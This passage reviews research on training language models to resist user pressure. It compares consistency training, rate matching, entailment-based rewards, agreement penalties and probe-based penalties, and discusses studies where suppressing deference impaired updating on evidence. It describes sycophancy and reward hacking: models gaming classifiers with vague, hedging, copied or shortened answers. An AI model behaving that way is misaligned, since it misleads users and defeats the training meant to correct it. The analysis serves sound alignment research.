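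BCT trains the model to imitate a stored text. The version by Han and colleagues instead scores answers that the model writes under pressure, as GRPO does. Across three models, this version reduced the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while imitation reduced it to 11.2%. Imitation also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 points, while Han and colleagues' version kept them within about 7 points of where they started.

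The closest relative of a drift reward is rate matching, from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It uses GRPO and compares how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. Each pressured answer earns

r = −(p − p_ref)(T − p)

where p is the rate under pressure, p_ref is the rate without it, and T is 1 if this particular answer follows the suggestion and 0 if it does not. With p at 40% and p_ref at 5%, an answer that follows the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns +0.14. Once the rates match, every answer earns zero. A model that would choose that option 5% of the time anyway can go on doing so, whereas R_p, which relies on one stored baseline, would penalise it each time. Rate matching pays for this precision with 128 samples for each version of each question.

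| Method | What it compares with the unpressured case | What it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The full text of the answer | Stored answers |
| ACT | Internal activations on the prompt | Prompts only |
| Han and colleagues | The probability of each token | The model's own pressured answers |
| Imran and colleagues | How often it gives the suggested answer | The model's own pressured answers |
| R_p | Whether the baseline contradicts the answer | The model's own pressured answers |

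The choice of what to compare affects what else the model learns. Imran and colleagues found that BCT made models much less likely to mention the cue when it still swayed them. The clean answers never mention a cue, so imitating them teaches the model not to mention one. Rate matching largely avoided this. R_p should too, because an answer that names the laureate and still rejects basic income does not contradict the baseline.

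The paired evidence is a more important difference. In the consistency experiments, a model can do well by ignoring the added text, and nothing tests whether its answer would change if the facts did. R_p compares answers under C and C' with opposite baselines, so a model that ignores the whole prompt scores badly in half the cells.

### When the baseline is wrong or out of date

Consistency methods assume that the model behaves well without pressure. Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately violated this assumption in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, though the BCT runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. The researchers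 attribute the increase to the models' answers to clean prompts, which often already contained the fault. Ordinary instruction-tuned models seem to be at less risk. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models altered in this way, but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

The passage limits the damage a drift reward can do, because the model only has to read the passage correctly, not already know the answer. But when the model misreads the passage and the filter lets the pair through, R_p penalises the completions that follow the evidence.

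A baseline that was good when sampled can also become outdated. Mohsin and colleagues store theirs before training, so an improving model is still compared with its earlier answers. In an extreme case of outdated targets, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to imitate answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. R_p should be far less sensitive to outdated baselines than imitation is, because a better-argued version of the baseline's position doesn't contradict it and so loses no reward. R_p penalizes improvement only when the improved model would rightly reverse its earlier answer.

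Imran and colleagues sample new unpressured answers throughout training so that these answers don't become outdated. But the same model produces both the pressured and unpressured answers, so the target can shift as the model changes. They describe an optional reward that ties the unpressured rate to its initial value, but they did not need it in their experiments.

### When the user has a point

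Suppose the laureate also argues that the studies of labour supply covered schemes that withdraw the payment as people earn more, which a universal payment would not do. If that is true, the model should soften its position. But the stored baseline was written without this argument, so R_p penalises a change of position whether the argument or the laureate's title caused it.

The obvious fix is to sample a new baseline from a prompt that keeps the argument and removes the title. This works when the title can be removed without changing the argument, but Imran and colleagues point out that hints about what a user wants are often spread through the text and hard to remove. The users in Mohsin and colleagues' training prompts never offer arguments, which avoids the problem but also means the model is never trained to change its answer when a user gives a good reason.

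In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence, then gave them real evidence against their wrong answers. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to empty objections 32.9 points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected its errors 53.7 points less often when shown a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same note as their own view. Such losses were common, but on questions about obscure people and works, the same model gave in 41.9 points less often and used the reference note 9.6 points more. Adding examples of justified updating to the training reduced the conflict between resisting empty objections and accepting evidence, but did not remove it.

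Gupta and colleagues tested BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. After training, suggestions of the correct answer had lost about as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one, even on the same questions. This is only a limited criticism of the methods, because the suggestions came with no evidence and the test used questions that the model got wrong by itself, so it had little basis for telling good suggestions from bad. The finding is still a reason for caution about any reward that treats all movement towards the user as a fault. The methods worked well when the suggestion came before the answer options, as in training, but usually much less well when it came after them. Mohsin and colleagues always place the pressure between the passage and the question, which could limit their training in a similar way.

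### Vague answers

R_p has a weakness even with a perfect baseline and a perfect classifier. It penalises contradiction, and a vague answer contradicts nothing. Take four completions in the cell with the laureate and the passage against basic income, with invented values of c:

| Completion | c | R_p | Advantage from R_p alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects basic income, citing the figures | 0.02 | 0.98 | +0.65 |
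| Rejects it in general terms | 0.03 | 0.97 | +0.63 |
| Says both sides have merit | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0.97 | 0.03 | −1.73 |

The non-committal answer has moved away from the baseline in meaning, but training would increase its probability almost as much as that of the two answers that hold their position. Irrelevant text would score just as well. One of the untrained model's replies about basic income began with a remark on gift cards for travellers, and a completion containing only that remark would contradict neither baseline.

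Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and an early version of their training did collapse into short, hedging answers. But a neutral answer isn't always evasive. One Finnish pilot and one study of a stipend are weak evidence for a national policy, and an answer that is neutral for this reason may be better reasoned than the baseline. R_p doesn't distinguish such an answer from an empty one, because c is low for both.

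## Entailment and contradiction as separate measurements

R_p gives a vague answer nearly the maximum score because 1 − c is the sum of the entailment and neutral probabilities, and R_p doesn't distinguish between them. A vague answer has low e as well as low c, so a reward needs e to distinguish it from an answer whose position hasn't changed.

The table adds invented values of e to the four completions scored earlier on R_p alone, and the second completion now includes a new argument. The last three columns give the advantage each completion would receive if the reward consisted of that column's term alone.

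| Completion | e | c | Neutral | R_p = 1 − c | R_c = e | R_pos = e − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects basic income, citing the figures | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.65 | +1.71 | +1.35 |
| Rejects it and adds an argument about inflation | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.82 | +0.63 | −0.35 | +0.19 |
| Says both sides have merit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | +0.45 | −0.63 | −0.07 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −1.73 | −0.74 | −1.46 |

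### Context fidelity and position consistency

Mohsin and colleagues use e in two components. The first, context fidelity, is R_c = e and is meant to make answers respond to the evidence. Like R_p, it uses the baseline that matches the passage, so an answer that endorses basic income in a C' cell gets almost no reward.

The second, position consistency, is R_pos = e − c in the C' cells and zero in the C cells. Mohsin and colleagues add it because they think a model could satisfy both R_p and R_c with empty, neutral answers. Such answers do score well on R_p, but they score badly on R_c, which already removes much of the incentive to give them. R_pos uses the same two probabilities as R_c, so it mainly gives them more weight in the C' cells. The extra weight is sensible there because those are the only cells where following the evidence means disagreeing with the user.

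The table also shows a drawback of using R_c alone. It would make the second completion less probable, even though that completion rejects basic income and gives a further reason for doing so. Whether this happens in practice depends on which text has to entail the other.

### The direction of entailment

The order of the two texts matters because, according to *Focus On Facts* (2026), a premise entails a hypothesis only when every fact in the hypothesis is also in the premise.

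In their prose, Mohsin and colleagues describe R_c as requiring the response to entail the baseline. Their formula does the opposite. It makes the baseline the premise and the response the hypothesis, so it tests whether the baseline entails the response. Suppose the baseline rejects basic income and cites the labour and cost figures:

| Completion | Baseline as premise (the formula) | Completion as premise (the prose) |
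|---|---|---|
| Only rejects basic income | Entailed | Neutral |
| Rejects it and repeats both figures | Entailed | Entailed |
| Does the same and adds an argument about inflation | Neutral | Entailed |

The formula penalizes an answer for adding to the baseline but not for leaving parts of it out, whereas the prose version requires the answer to cover everything in the baseline and allows it to add more.

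Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, sets out the usual rule that a premise entails a hypothesis only if it entails every separate fact in it. If one fact has no support and none contradicts the premise, the hypothesis is neutral, so a single unsupported addition is enough to change the label from entailment. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) accordingly lists additional content as a standard type of neutral pair.

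Real classifiers can give an answer a lower score even when its extra words add no new fact. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, collected 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. NLI classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29.

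### A possible cause of the low fidelity scores

Mohsin and colleagues also average e over their test answers to measure how faithfully a model follows its evidence. On factual questions, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.14 before training and between 0.12 and 0.18 after. Taken at face value, these scores mean that even the trained models rarely followed their passages.

Another of their results makes that unlikely. On factual questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B kept its position in 96.9% of cases, where keeping its position meant that the probability of contradiction with the baseline stayed below 0.35. So c can't have averaged more than about 0.37, even if it was 1 in every remaining case. With e averaging 0.18, the neutral probability must have averaged at least 0.45. The classifier apparently scored many answers as neither following from their baselines nor contradicting them.

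The most plausible reason is that the answers added material, although this is an inference. The baselines are two or three sentences long, and the two about basic income are about 44 words each. The trained model's answers averaged about 271 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Training gave no reward to completions under 60 words, so a model that repeated its basic-income baseline word for word would have received none. R_c then penalised anything in a longer answer that didn't follow from the baseline. As a rough illustration, if an answer makes 12 claims and each has an independent 85% chance of counting as entailed, all 12 will count as entailed only 14% of the time.

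The low fidelity scores may instead result from a different definition of the score. In an appendix, Mohsin and colleagues define it as entailment between the answers given under the two opposing passages. To check their measures, they replaced every pressured answer with its own baseline. Under the first definition, the score should then have been close to 1, because a text entails itself, but it was 0.0013. If the same calculation produced the main results, the low scores have little to do with added facts. Running the classifier in both directions on the same answers would help to decide between the two explanations. If added facts are the cause, entailment should rise sharply when the answer is the premise, provided the answer also repeats the baseline's figures.

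Reversing the direction for training would instead penalise an answer that rejects basic income for good but different reasons, because it omits the baseline's figures. Requiring entailment both ways, as *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does to decide whether two answers mean the same, would penalise both additions and omissions. Comparing only the positions might work better. The hypothesis could be the baseline's opening sentence, which its instructions require to state a position, and the premise could be the whole completion. New arguments would then not be penalised.

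### How reliable the classifier is

Huang tested the classifier that Mohsin and colleagues use, nli-deberta-v3-base, and found it 92.4% accurate on SNLI, a standard collection of short sentence pairs. However, 89.2% of the hypotheses in that test contain a single fact, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the classifier would be on a 200-word argument. Huang also trained a smaller model of the same family on SNLI. It was 84.2% accurate on hypotheses with two facts and 76.5% on those with three. Too few hypotheses had four or more facts to extend the comparison.

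Rewording a text can also change how an NLI model scores it. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning and scored them with six automatic measures of accuracy. The scores of the two measures built on NLI models shifted somewhat when a summary became shorter or used a logically equivalent negation. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, so some of the shifts may reflect faulty rewriting. Giving these two measures more of the source text also helped little.

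Negation is a particular concern here because the correct position in the basic-income C' cells is that governments should *not* adopt the policy. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that words such as "not" and "never" are strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI, and that classifiers can learn to rely on them. That shortcut would raise c for the answers that resist the laureate. The contradiction score of 0.981 between the two basic-income baselines doesn't rule it out, since the second baseline both contains "not" and contradicts the first. A better check would compare the second baseline with a paraphrase of itself.

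An NLI model may also score polite disagreement wrongly. A good reply to the laureate might begin "Even though basic income would give people some security". *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an NLI model sometimes treated a clause introduced by "even though" as if the sentence denied it. The model also tended to give high entailment scores to sentences that shared words with the premise, even meaningless ones.

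Such shortcuts matter more in a reward than in an ordinary test. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reviews studies in which classifiers recovered the correct label from the hypothesis alone. In R_c and R_pos, the hypothesis is the completion, the text that training changes. Length could be one such shortcut. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) found that neutral was the most common label for hypotheses of 31 tokens or more in a Chinese NLI dataset. If the English training data have a similar pattern, long answers would get a lower e even when they add nothing.

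### Training on entailment

Researchers used entailment as a reward for summarisation before anyone applied it to sycophancy. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) aimed to stop summaries of news articles from including claims that the articles didn't support. The researchers treated the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and used the logarithm of the entailment probability as the reward, together with a KL penalty. Their classifier gave only two labels, entailed or not entailed.

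With an 11-billion-parameter model and a weak penalty, the share of summaries that the classifier labeled as entailed rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. The share that human raters considered fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, so the summaries did improve, but the classifier greatly overstated their accuracy. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that the article didn't mention, and the classifier failed to flag most of them.

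The summaries also shrank, from an average of 21.7 tokens to 17.7. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the new summary had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a reason. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". Raters still judged 78.0% of the new summaries to cover the important content, up from 61.6%, and 61.0% to be concise, up from 35.0%. But when the researchers trained a model of 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

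Using the source as the premise is right for a summary, which should contain nothing that its source lacks. An answer to a user doesn't have to stay within its baseline, which is only one short sample of what the model might have written. As with summaries, the model also has an incentive to leave things out. A single sentence rejecting basic income would get nearly full R_c, and only the 60-word minimum rules it out.

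Newer models exploit this kind of reward as well. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that an automatic checker found supported by the passages. It rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, while the answers got worse:

| Training | Words copied from the passages | Average length | Refusals | Contains the expected answer |
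|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each penalty suppressed copying but encouraged refusals and emptier answers. The figures don't apply directly to R_c, because the checker compares an answer with the passages instead of a baseline and doesn't use the three NLI labels. But R_c has a similar weakness, since a completion could repeat the labour and cost figures without stating whether governments should adopt basic income. That completion would follow from the baseline and contradict nothing in it, so it could score well on R_p, R_c and R_pos, and a word-based hedge detector probably wouldn't flag it.

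Pham and colleagues had more success when they scored each sentence separately. A sentence earned credit only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it, and the checker would not have accepted it from the question alone. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%. The third condition could help against vague answers to a laureate, although it wouldn't force the model to take a side.

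Mohsin and colleagues argue that their model isn't exploiting the classifier, because removing one component mostly worsens one of their measures and leaves the others nearly unchanged. But the same classifier produces those measures, so this test can't detect outputs that the classifier misjudges. Pham and colleagues tested their method more convincingly, using human readers and checkers that had played no part in training. The readers found 24.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before.

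### When a language model would judge better

A general-purpose language model could replace the classifier. It could judge whether two texts take the same position even when one adds a new argument, includes a concession or is longer. The classifier is probably good enough when an answer flatly reverses its baseline, so the language model's advantage would be on longer and less direct answers.

Language-model judges also have trouble with ambiguous cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), their accuracy was 96–97% overall but only 62–66% on ambiguous items, depending on the prompt. Answers that call the evidence mixed may well be ambiguous in this sense. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which uses language models as NLI judges, estimates that a panel of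 nine is worth about two independent votes.

These judges have biases that training can exploit. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, language-model judges also tended to prefer sycophantic answers. Showing the judge only the baseline and the completion, without the user's message, should reduce this second bias.

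*Shaping Explanations* (2025) notes that cost is the usual reason for choosing a small classifier. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that one judgement by GPT-6 Astra on a task involving images costs about $0.017 and takes two seconds. Mohsin and colleagues have 800 groups of questions and passages, with six cells per group and four completions per cell, so one pass through their data requires 19,200 judgements. At that rate, a pass would cost about $330 and take nearly 11 hours if the judgements ran one at a time. This is affordable for an experiment of their size, and comparing two short texts should be cheaper than judging images, but the cost would rise quickly in a large training run.

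It would be cheaper to send the language model only the completions that the classifier labels neutral. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a similar cascade for grading answers against rubrics. The cascade cut costs but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, because both kinds of judge tended to be wrong about the same items. A cascade might help more in a sycophancy reward if added arguments don't cause language models the same difficulty as the NLI classifier.

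## Penalising agreement with the user

Drift, entailment and contradiction all compare an answer with its baseline. Mohsin and colleagues add a component that compares the answer with the user's claim, so that a model loses reward for echoing that claim.

Agreement here means endorsing the user's claim, whether true or false. Sycophancy is narrower. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, for example, count endorsing the user's stance as a sycophantic failure only if the stance is false. Across the six basic-income cells, a model that follows its evidence agrees with the user half the time, so a model that never agreed would be over-correcting.

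### The penalty and its targets

The component is

R_g = h + u

where h is the hedge flag and u the probability that the user's claim entails the completion. The total reward subtracts R_g, multiplied by a weight. Its targets are answers that avoid taking a position, or go along with the user, while still scoring moderately on the other components. Mohsin and colleagues' example is the untrained model's non-committal reply to the economist, which they count as both hedging and endorsing the claim.

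The table shows R_g for four completions in the cell with the laureate and the passage against basic income. The values of h and u are invented, and the last column shows the advantage if the reward were −R_g alone.

| Completion | h | u | R_g | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects basic income, citing the figures | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.99 |
| Rejects it and adds an argument about inflation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.99 |
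| Says both sides have merit | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −1.14 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.85 |

Unlike R_p, the penalty separates the vague answer from the two that hold their position. It also scores the answer with the new argument as highly as the one that repeats the baseline, which R_c does not. But because the penalty adds h and u, one hedging phrase lowers the score as much as a complete endorsement. The vague answer therefore scores lower than the one that gives in, and the other components have to correct this ranking.

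### When the user is right

When the laureate is paired with the passage about the Finnish pilot, the correct answer and the user both support basic income. R_g depends only on the completion and the claim, so it penalises a sentence endorsing the claim by the same amount whichever passage the model has read.

Mohsin and colleagues write that u is elevated "precisely when the model capitulates to authority". That can hold only in the C' cells, and even there a model that ignores its passage would raise u without any pressure. In the C cells, u should be high when the model reasons well. Their worked example assumes otherwise. An answer that begins by saying basic income would significantly reduce poverty, and then cites the pilot, gets a "low" R_g under C, while a reply with nearly the same claim gets a "high" R_g under C'. The formula can't produce that difference, since the passage isn't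 one of its inputs. They criticise preference scores for failing to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, but R_g also fails to separate them and penalises both.

How much harm this does depends on the weights. Call the weights on R_p, R_c and R_g w_p, w_c and w_g. In a C cell, compare an answer that agrees, with c near 0, to one that rejects basic income, with c near 1 and e and u near 0. The rejection gets the higher reward only if

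w_g · u > w_p + w_c · e

With equal weights this can't happen, because u is at most 1. The penalty is more likely to harm how the model agrees. Suppose two completions support basic income, each with c = 0.02 and e = 0.60, but one confirms the laureate's claim (u = 0.80) and the other reports the pilot without confirming it (u = 0.10). With equal weights, their rewards are 0.78 and 1.48. Training would teach the model to side with a correct user without saying that the user is right.

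### Does u detect agreement?

This flaw may have had little effect in practice, because u seems to miss most agreement. Mohsin and colleagues checked their measures on constructed answers, including a condition in which every answer asserted the user's claim in the language of agreement, whatever the passage said. Their agreement score for that condition, which averages R_g over the six cells, should have been near 1 but was 0.0083. They treat the check as passed because the other conditions scored lower, at 0.0000, but that ordering doesn't show that the measure detects much agreement.

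The condition that used the baselines themselves as answers also suggests that the detector does not count siding with the user as agreement. The detector gave these answers a score of 0.0000. Half of the baselines favour basic income or the equivalent side of another question, so a detector that did count siding with the user would have given a score of about 0.5.

The direction of entailment is a likely cause, as it was for R_c. The claim is the premise and the completion is the hypothesis. "Basic income would reduce poverty and provide security" doesn't entail that a Nobel laureate is absolutely right, that the evidence is conclusive, or any statement about Finland. A long answer can therefore endorse the claim completely and still be neutral towards it in this direction. Swapping the two would work better, since the purpose is to detect whether the answer commits the model to what the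 user said.

If u is this insensitive on ordinary answers too, R_g is mostly a penalty on hedging. When Mohsin and colleagues trained without R_g, the agreement score rose from 0 to 0.2871, while their other measures changed by 0.003 or less. They take this as evidence that suppressing agreement is separate from resisting pressure. But the rise could come almost entirely from answers with h = 1, in which case about 29% of answers hedged and the experiment would provide little evidence about agreement. Reporting the averages of h and u separately would show whether this happened. Reversing the direction of entailment would probably make u detect agreement, but R_g would then fully penalise correct agreement.

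### When the evidence is mixed

The hedge flag has a similar problem. Suppose one passage contained both the Finnish pilot and the study in which basic income reduced labour supply. "The evidence is mixed" would be an accurate summary, but a word-based detector would still set h to 1. A good baseline would include the same statement, so R_c would reward the completion for following the baseline while R_g penalised it for the words they share.

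Mohsin and colleagues' training data contain few cases, if any, in which hedging is right, because each passage supports one side and the two baselines must contradict each other. When the untrained model told the economist that the evidence was mixed, the passage it had been given was entirely negative, so the penalty was deserved. But a model trained on these questions may also stop hedging on questions where the evidence is divided.

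That could easily happen with one of their test questions, in which a physics teacher has said that hot water always freezes faster than cold, and the passage says that this effect depends heavily on experimental conditions. Their reference answer calls the effect "contested and condition-dependent", wording that a hedge detector might flag. They also suggest that their trained model's directness can sometimes override "appropriate epistemic humility" when users describe an emotional investment in a view.

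### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from growing

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia keep the preference score, which makes a model more sycophantic when the score favours agreement, and look for the smallest change that would prevent the increase. They require that, on a prompt where the user's belief is false, training must not raise the model's probability of agreeing. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to π_β, the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

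If π_β already agrees no more often than p, nothing needs to change. Otherwise, the divergence of any candidate policy from π_β has three parts:

1. the difference in how often the two policies agree;
2. the difference in how they distribute probability among agreeing answers;
3. the same difference among correcting answers.

The second and third parts are zero if the new policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group. The first is smallest when the agreement rate falls only as far as it must, to p. The best policy therefore scales down the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor. Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of those answers does this, because it multiplies their weights by e^(−βλ), where β is again 1 divided by the KL coefficient.

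To find λ, let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) over the original policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its correcting answers. After training with the penalty, the probability of agreeing is

p · e^(−βλ) · m₁ / [p · e^(−βλ) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀]

This equals p when e^(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ, and using zero when no penalty is needed, gives

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the earlier two-answer example, β was 5, agreeing scored 0.2 more than rejecting, and training raised agreement from 30% to 54%. Here m₁/m₀ is e^(5 × 0.2), so a penalty of λ = 0.2 keeps agreement at 30%. With more answers, λ can differ from the gap in average reward. In the example where every agreeing answer scored 1 and one correction in ten scored 5, the gap was 0.5. At a KL coefficient of 5, however, the formula gives a penalty of only about 0.21, because the corrections that scored 5 already offset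 part of the bias.

The guarantee is modest, because a model that agreed with false claims 30% of the time before training may still do so afterwards. The result also applies to the ideal solution of the training problem, which real training only approximates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia did not train a model with the penalty.

How much the penalty reduces helpful agreement depends on how well the trainer can tell when the user is wrong. The full penalty applies only to prompts with a false stance, so in theory it doesn't discourage the model from agreeing with a correct user. But if a trainer applies the same λ of 0.2 when the user is right, and the reward would otherwise have raised the model's agreement from 70% to 86%, the penalty keeps agreement at 70%.

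Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also derive a version with one λ for all false-stance prompts, because calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and the values might not carry over to new prompts. This version limits agreement only on average, so sycophancy could still grow on some false-stance prompts. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement during training. They warn that neutral answers and soft endorsements are hard to tell apart, and that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

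### Penalties based on a probe

Papadatos and Freedman had built a similar detector in 2024, but for sycophancy rather than agreement. They trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights applied to a reward model's internal activations, to separate answers labelled sycophantic from those labelled non-sycophantic. Two of their four training sets contained multiple-choice questions and two contained open-ended ones. For an open-ended answer, the probe used the average activation over all its tokens. They then subtracted the probe's score S, weighted by λ, from the original reward R, giving R̂ = R − λS.

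S is positive for answers the probe classes as sycophantic and negative for the rest, so subtracting it gives the rest a bonus. One answer to a question about staying true to one's values had an average score of −4.9, with the lowest scores on phrases such as "authenticity" and "integrity". Papadatos and Freedman take this as a sign that the probe tracks sycophancy and not just agreement. One example is weak evidence, and the low scores on those phrases could equally suggest that the probe rewards answers for sounding principled.

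In their test, a language model wrote feedback on each of 300 poems three times: with no opinion from the user, after the user said they liked the poem, and after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. The researchers measured sycophancy as how often a user's liking made the feedback more positive, minus how often a user's dislike did. This gap shrank under R̂. That doesn't show that the feedback became more accurate, because the test had no independent measure of the poems' quality, and a critic who disliked every poem equally would have a gap of zero.

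Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite this experiment as empirical validation of their single-λ penalty. It supports the penalty less strongly than that, because a user's liking for a poem is not a false belief, and because Papadatos and Freedman selected among finished answers without training the model on R̂. They also note that probes can be brittle and that theirs requires access to the reward model.

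A small student project at Stanford gives a reason to take the brittleness seriously. The student used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions where the user always believed a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a deference score between 0 and 1 from a language-model judge. In two runs, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, but a measure of sycophancy taken from the model's activations rose slightly, by about a tenth of its normal variation. When the student also penalised the activation measure, that measure dropped by more than one standard deviation and the judge's score hardly changed. The effects were small and came from one model and one task. They don't establish which measure was right, but they show that lowering one detector's score need not lower another's. Because the user was never right, the project couldn't test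 for over-correction.

### How much useful updating do models lose?

Two studies from the second half of 2026 measure over-correction directly. Neither trained a model with R_g, so their results apply to R_g only by analogy.

In August, Ma and colleagues tested four open models on questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, multi-step claims and algebra. Each model answered once and then received a second message. If its answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If its answer was wrong, it received a note supporting the correct one, either as a reference or as the user's own view. Before any further training, the averages across the four datasets were:

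| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Corrects itself after a reference note | Corrects itself when the user gives the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models changed their answers more readily for an empty objection than for evidence. Training against pressure reduced capitulation in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. Some of these losses were trivial. On obscure facts, Llama 3.2 used the user's notes 1.2 points less, although it used reference notes 5.0 points more. Other losses were severe. On algebra, Llama 3.1 corrected itself 18.3 points less often after a reference note and 53.2 points less often after one from the user, as if it had learned to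 discount whatever the user said. Qwen3 resisted pressure well before training, and the same training increased its capitulation on all four datasets.

The largest loss reported earlier, 53.7 points for Llama 3.1 on fact-checking, needs careful interpretation because the questions are true-or-false, so a model can correct an error just by switching its answer. Before training, Llama 3.1 switched away from 91.2% of its correct answers after an empty objection and from 79.9% of its wrong ones after a reference note. Some of what counted as updating was therefore probably a readiness to switch whenever challenged. Even so, training did not make the model more selective, since capitulation fell to roughly 58% and updating fell further, to roughly 26%.

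Ma and colleagues think capitulation and updating share internal mechanisms. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each, between 38% and 90% were the same, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. However, they found these neurons by comparing runs that had a second message with runs that had none. Neurons that respond to any second message would appear in both sets, so the overlap may overstate how closely the two behaviours are linked.

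In October, *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added the case that Ma and colleagues lacked, in which the user is right. Its benchmark, CoPE-Bench, presents each question in six ways: alone, with a correct user, with an incorrect user, with a passage supporting the usual answer, with a passage supporting a different answer, and with both an incorrect user and a conflicting passage. In the last case, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, so the reply shows which one the model followed. As in Mohsin and colleagues' data, the correct answer is whatever the passage supports.

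They compared methods that change how a model processes a prompt, without any training. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B, on the 182 questions it answered correctly when asked alone:

| Method | Follows an incorrect user | Follows a conflicting passage | Correct when the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% | 97.3% |
| Filtering the prompt | 9.3% | 31.3% | 92.9% |
| Decoding that favours the passage | 42.6% | 53.8% | 96.2% |
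| He and colleagues' method | 6.0% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

Filtering the prompt made the model capitulate less but also use evidence less, while favouring the passage increased both. He and colleagues avoided this trade-off by having the model first mark which words express pressure and which give relevant information. They then reduced its attention to the first and increased its attention to the second. The benefit came from distinguishing the two kinds of text. When they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen words, the difference between how often the model followed passages and how often it followed incorrect users fell from 54.1 points to 11.8.

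Removing the pressure completely cut the rate of following incorrect users to 1.9%, but accuracy with correct users fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. This is weak evidence of over-correction. The fall amounts to eight questions, all of which the model had answered correctly without help. It didn't need the user's hint to answer them, so the intervention itself probably disturbed its answers. The benchmark leaves out questions the model gets wrong by itself, where ignoring a knowledgeable user would do the most harm.

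### A penalty for conflicts only

These results favour a penalty that depends on the relation between the claim and the evidence. One version is

k · u + (1 − h_b) · h

where k is 1 if the evidence contradicts the user's claim and 0 otherwise, and h_b is 1 if the matching baseline hedges. An answer that agrees with the laureate after reading about the Finnish pilot now loses nothing, and one that agrees in defiance of its passage still loses u. A model may also call the evidence mixed whenever its unpressured answer did. For u to work, the completion would have to be the premise and the claim the hypothesis.

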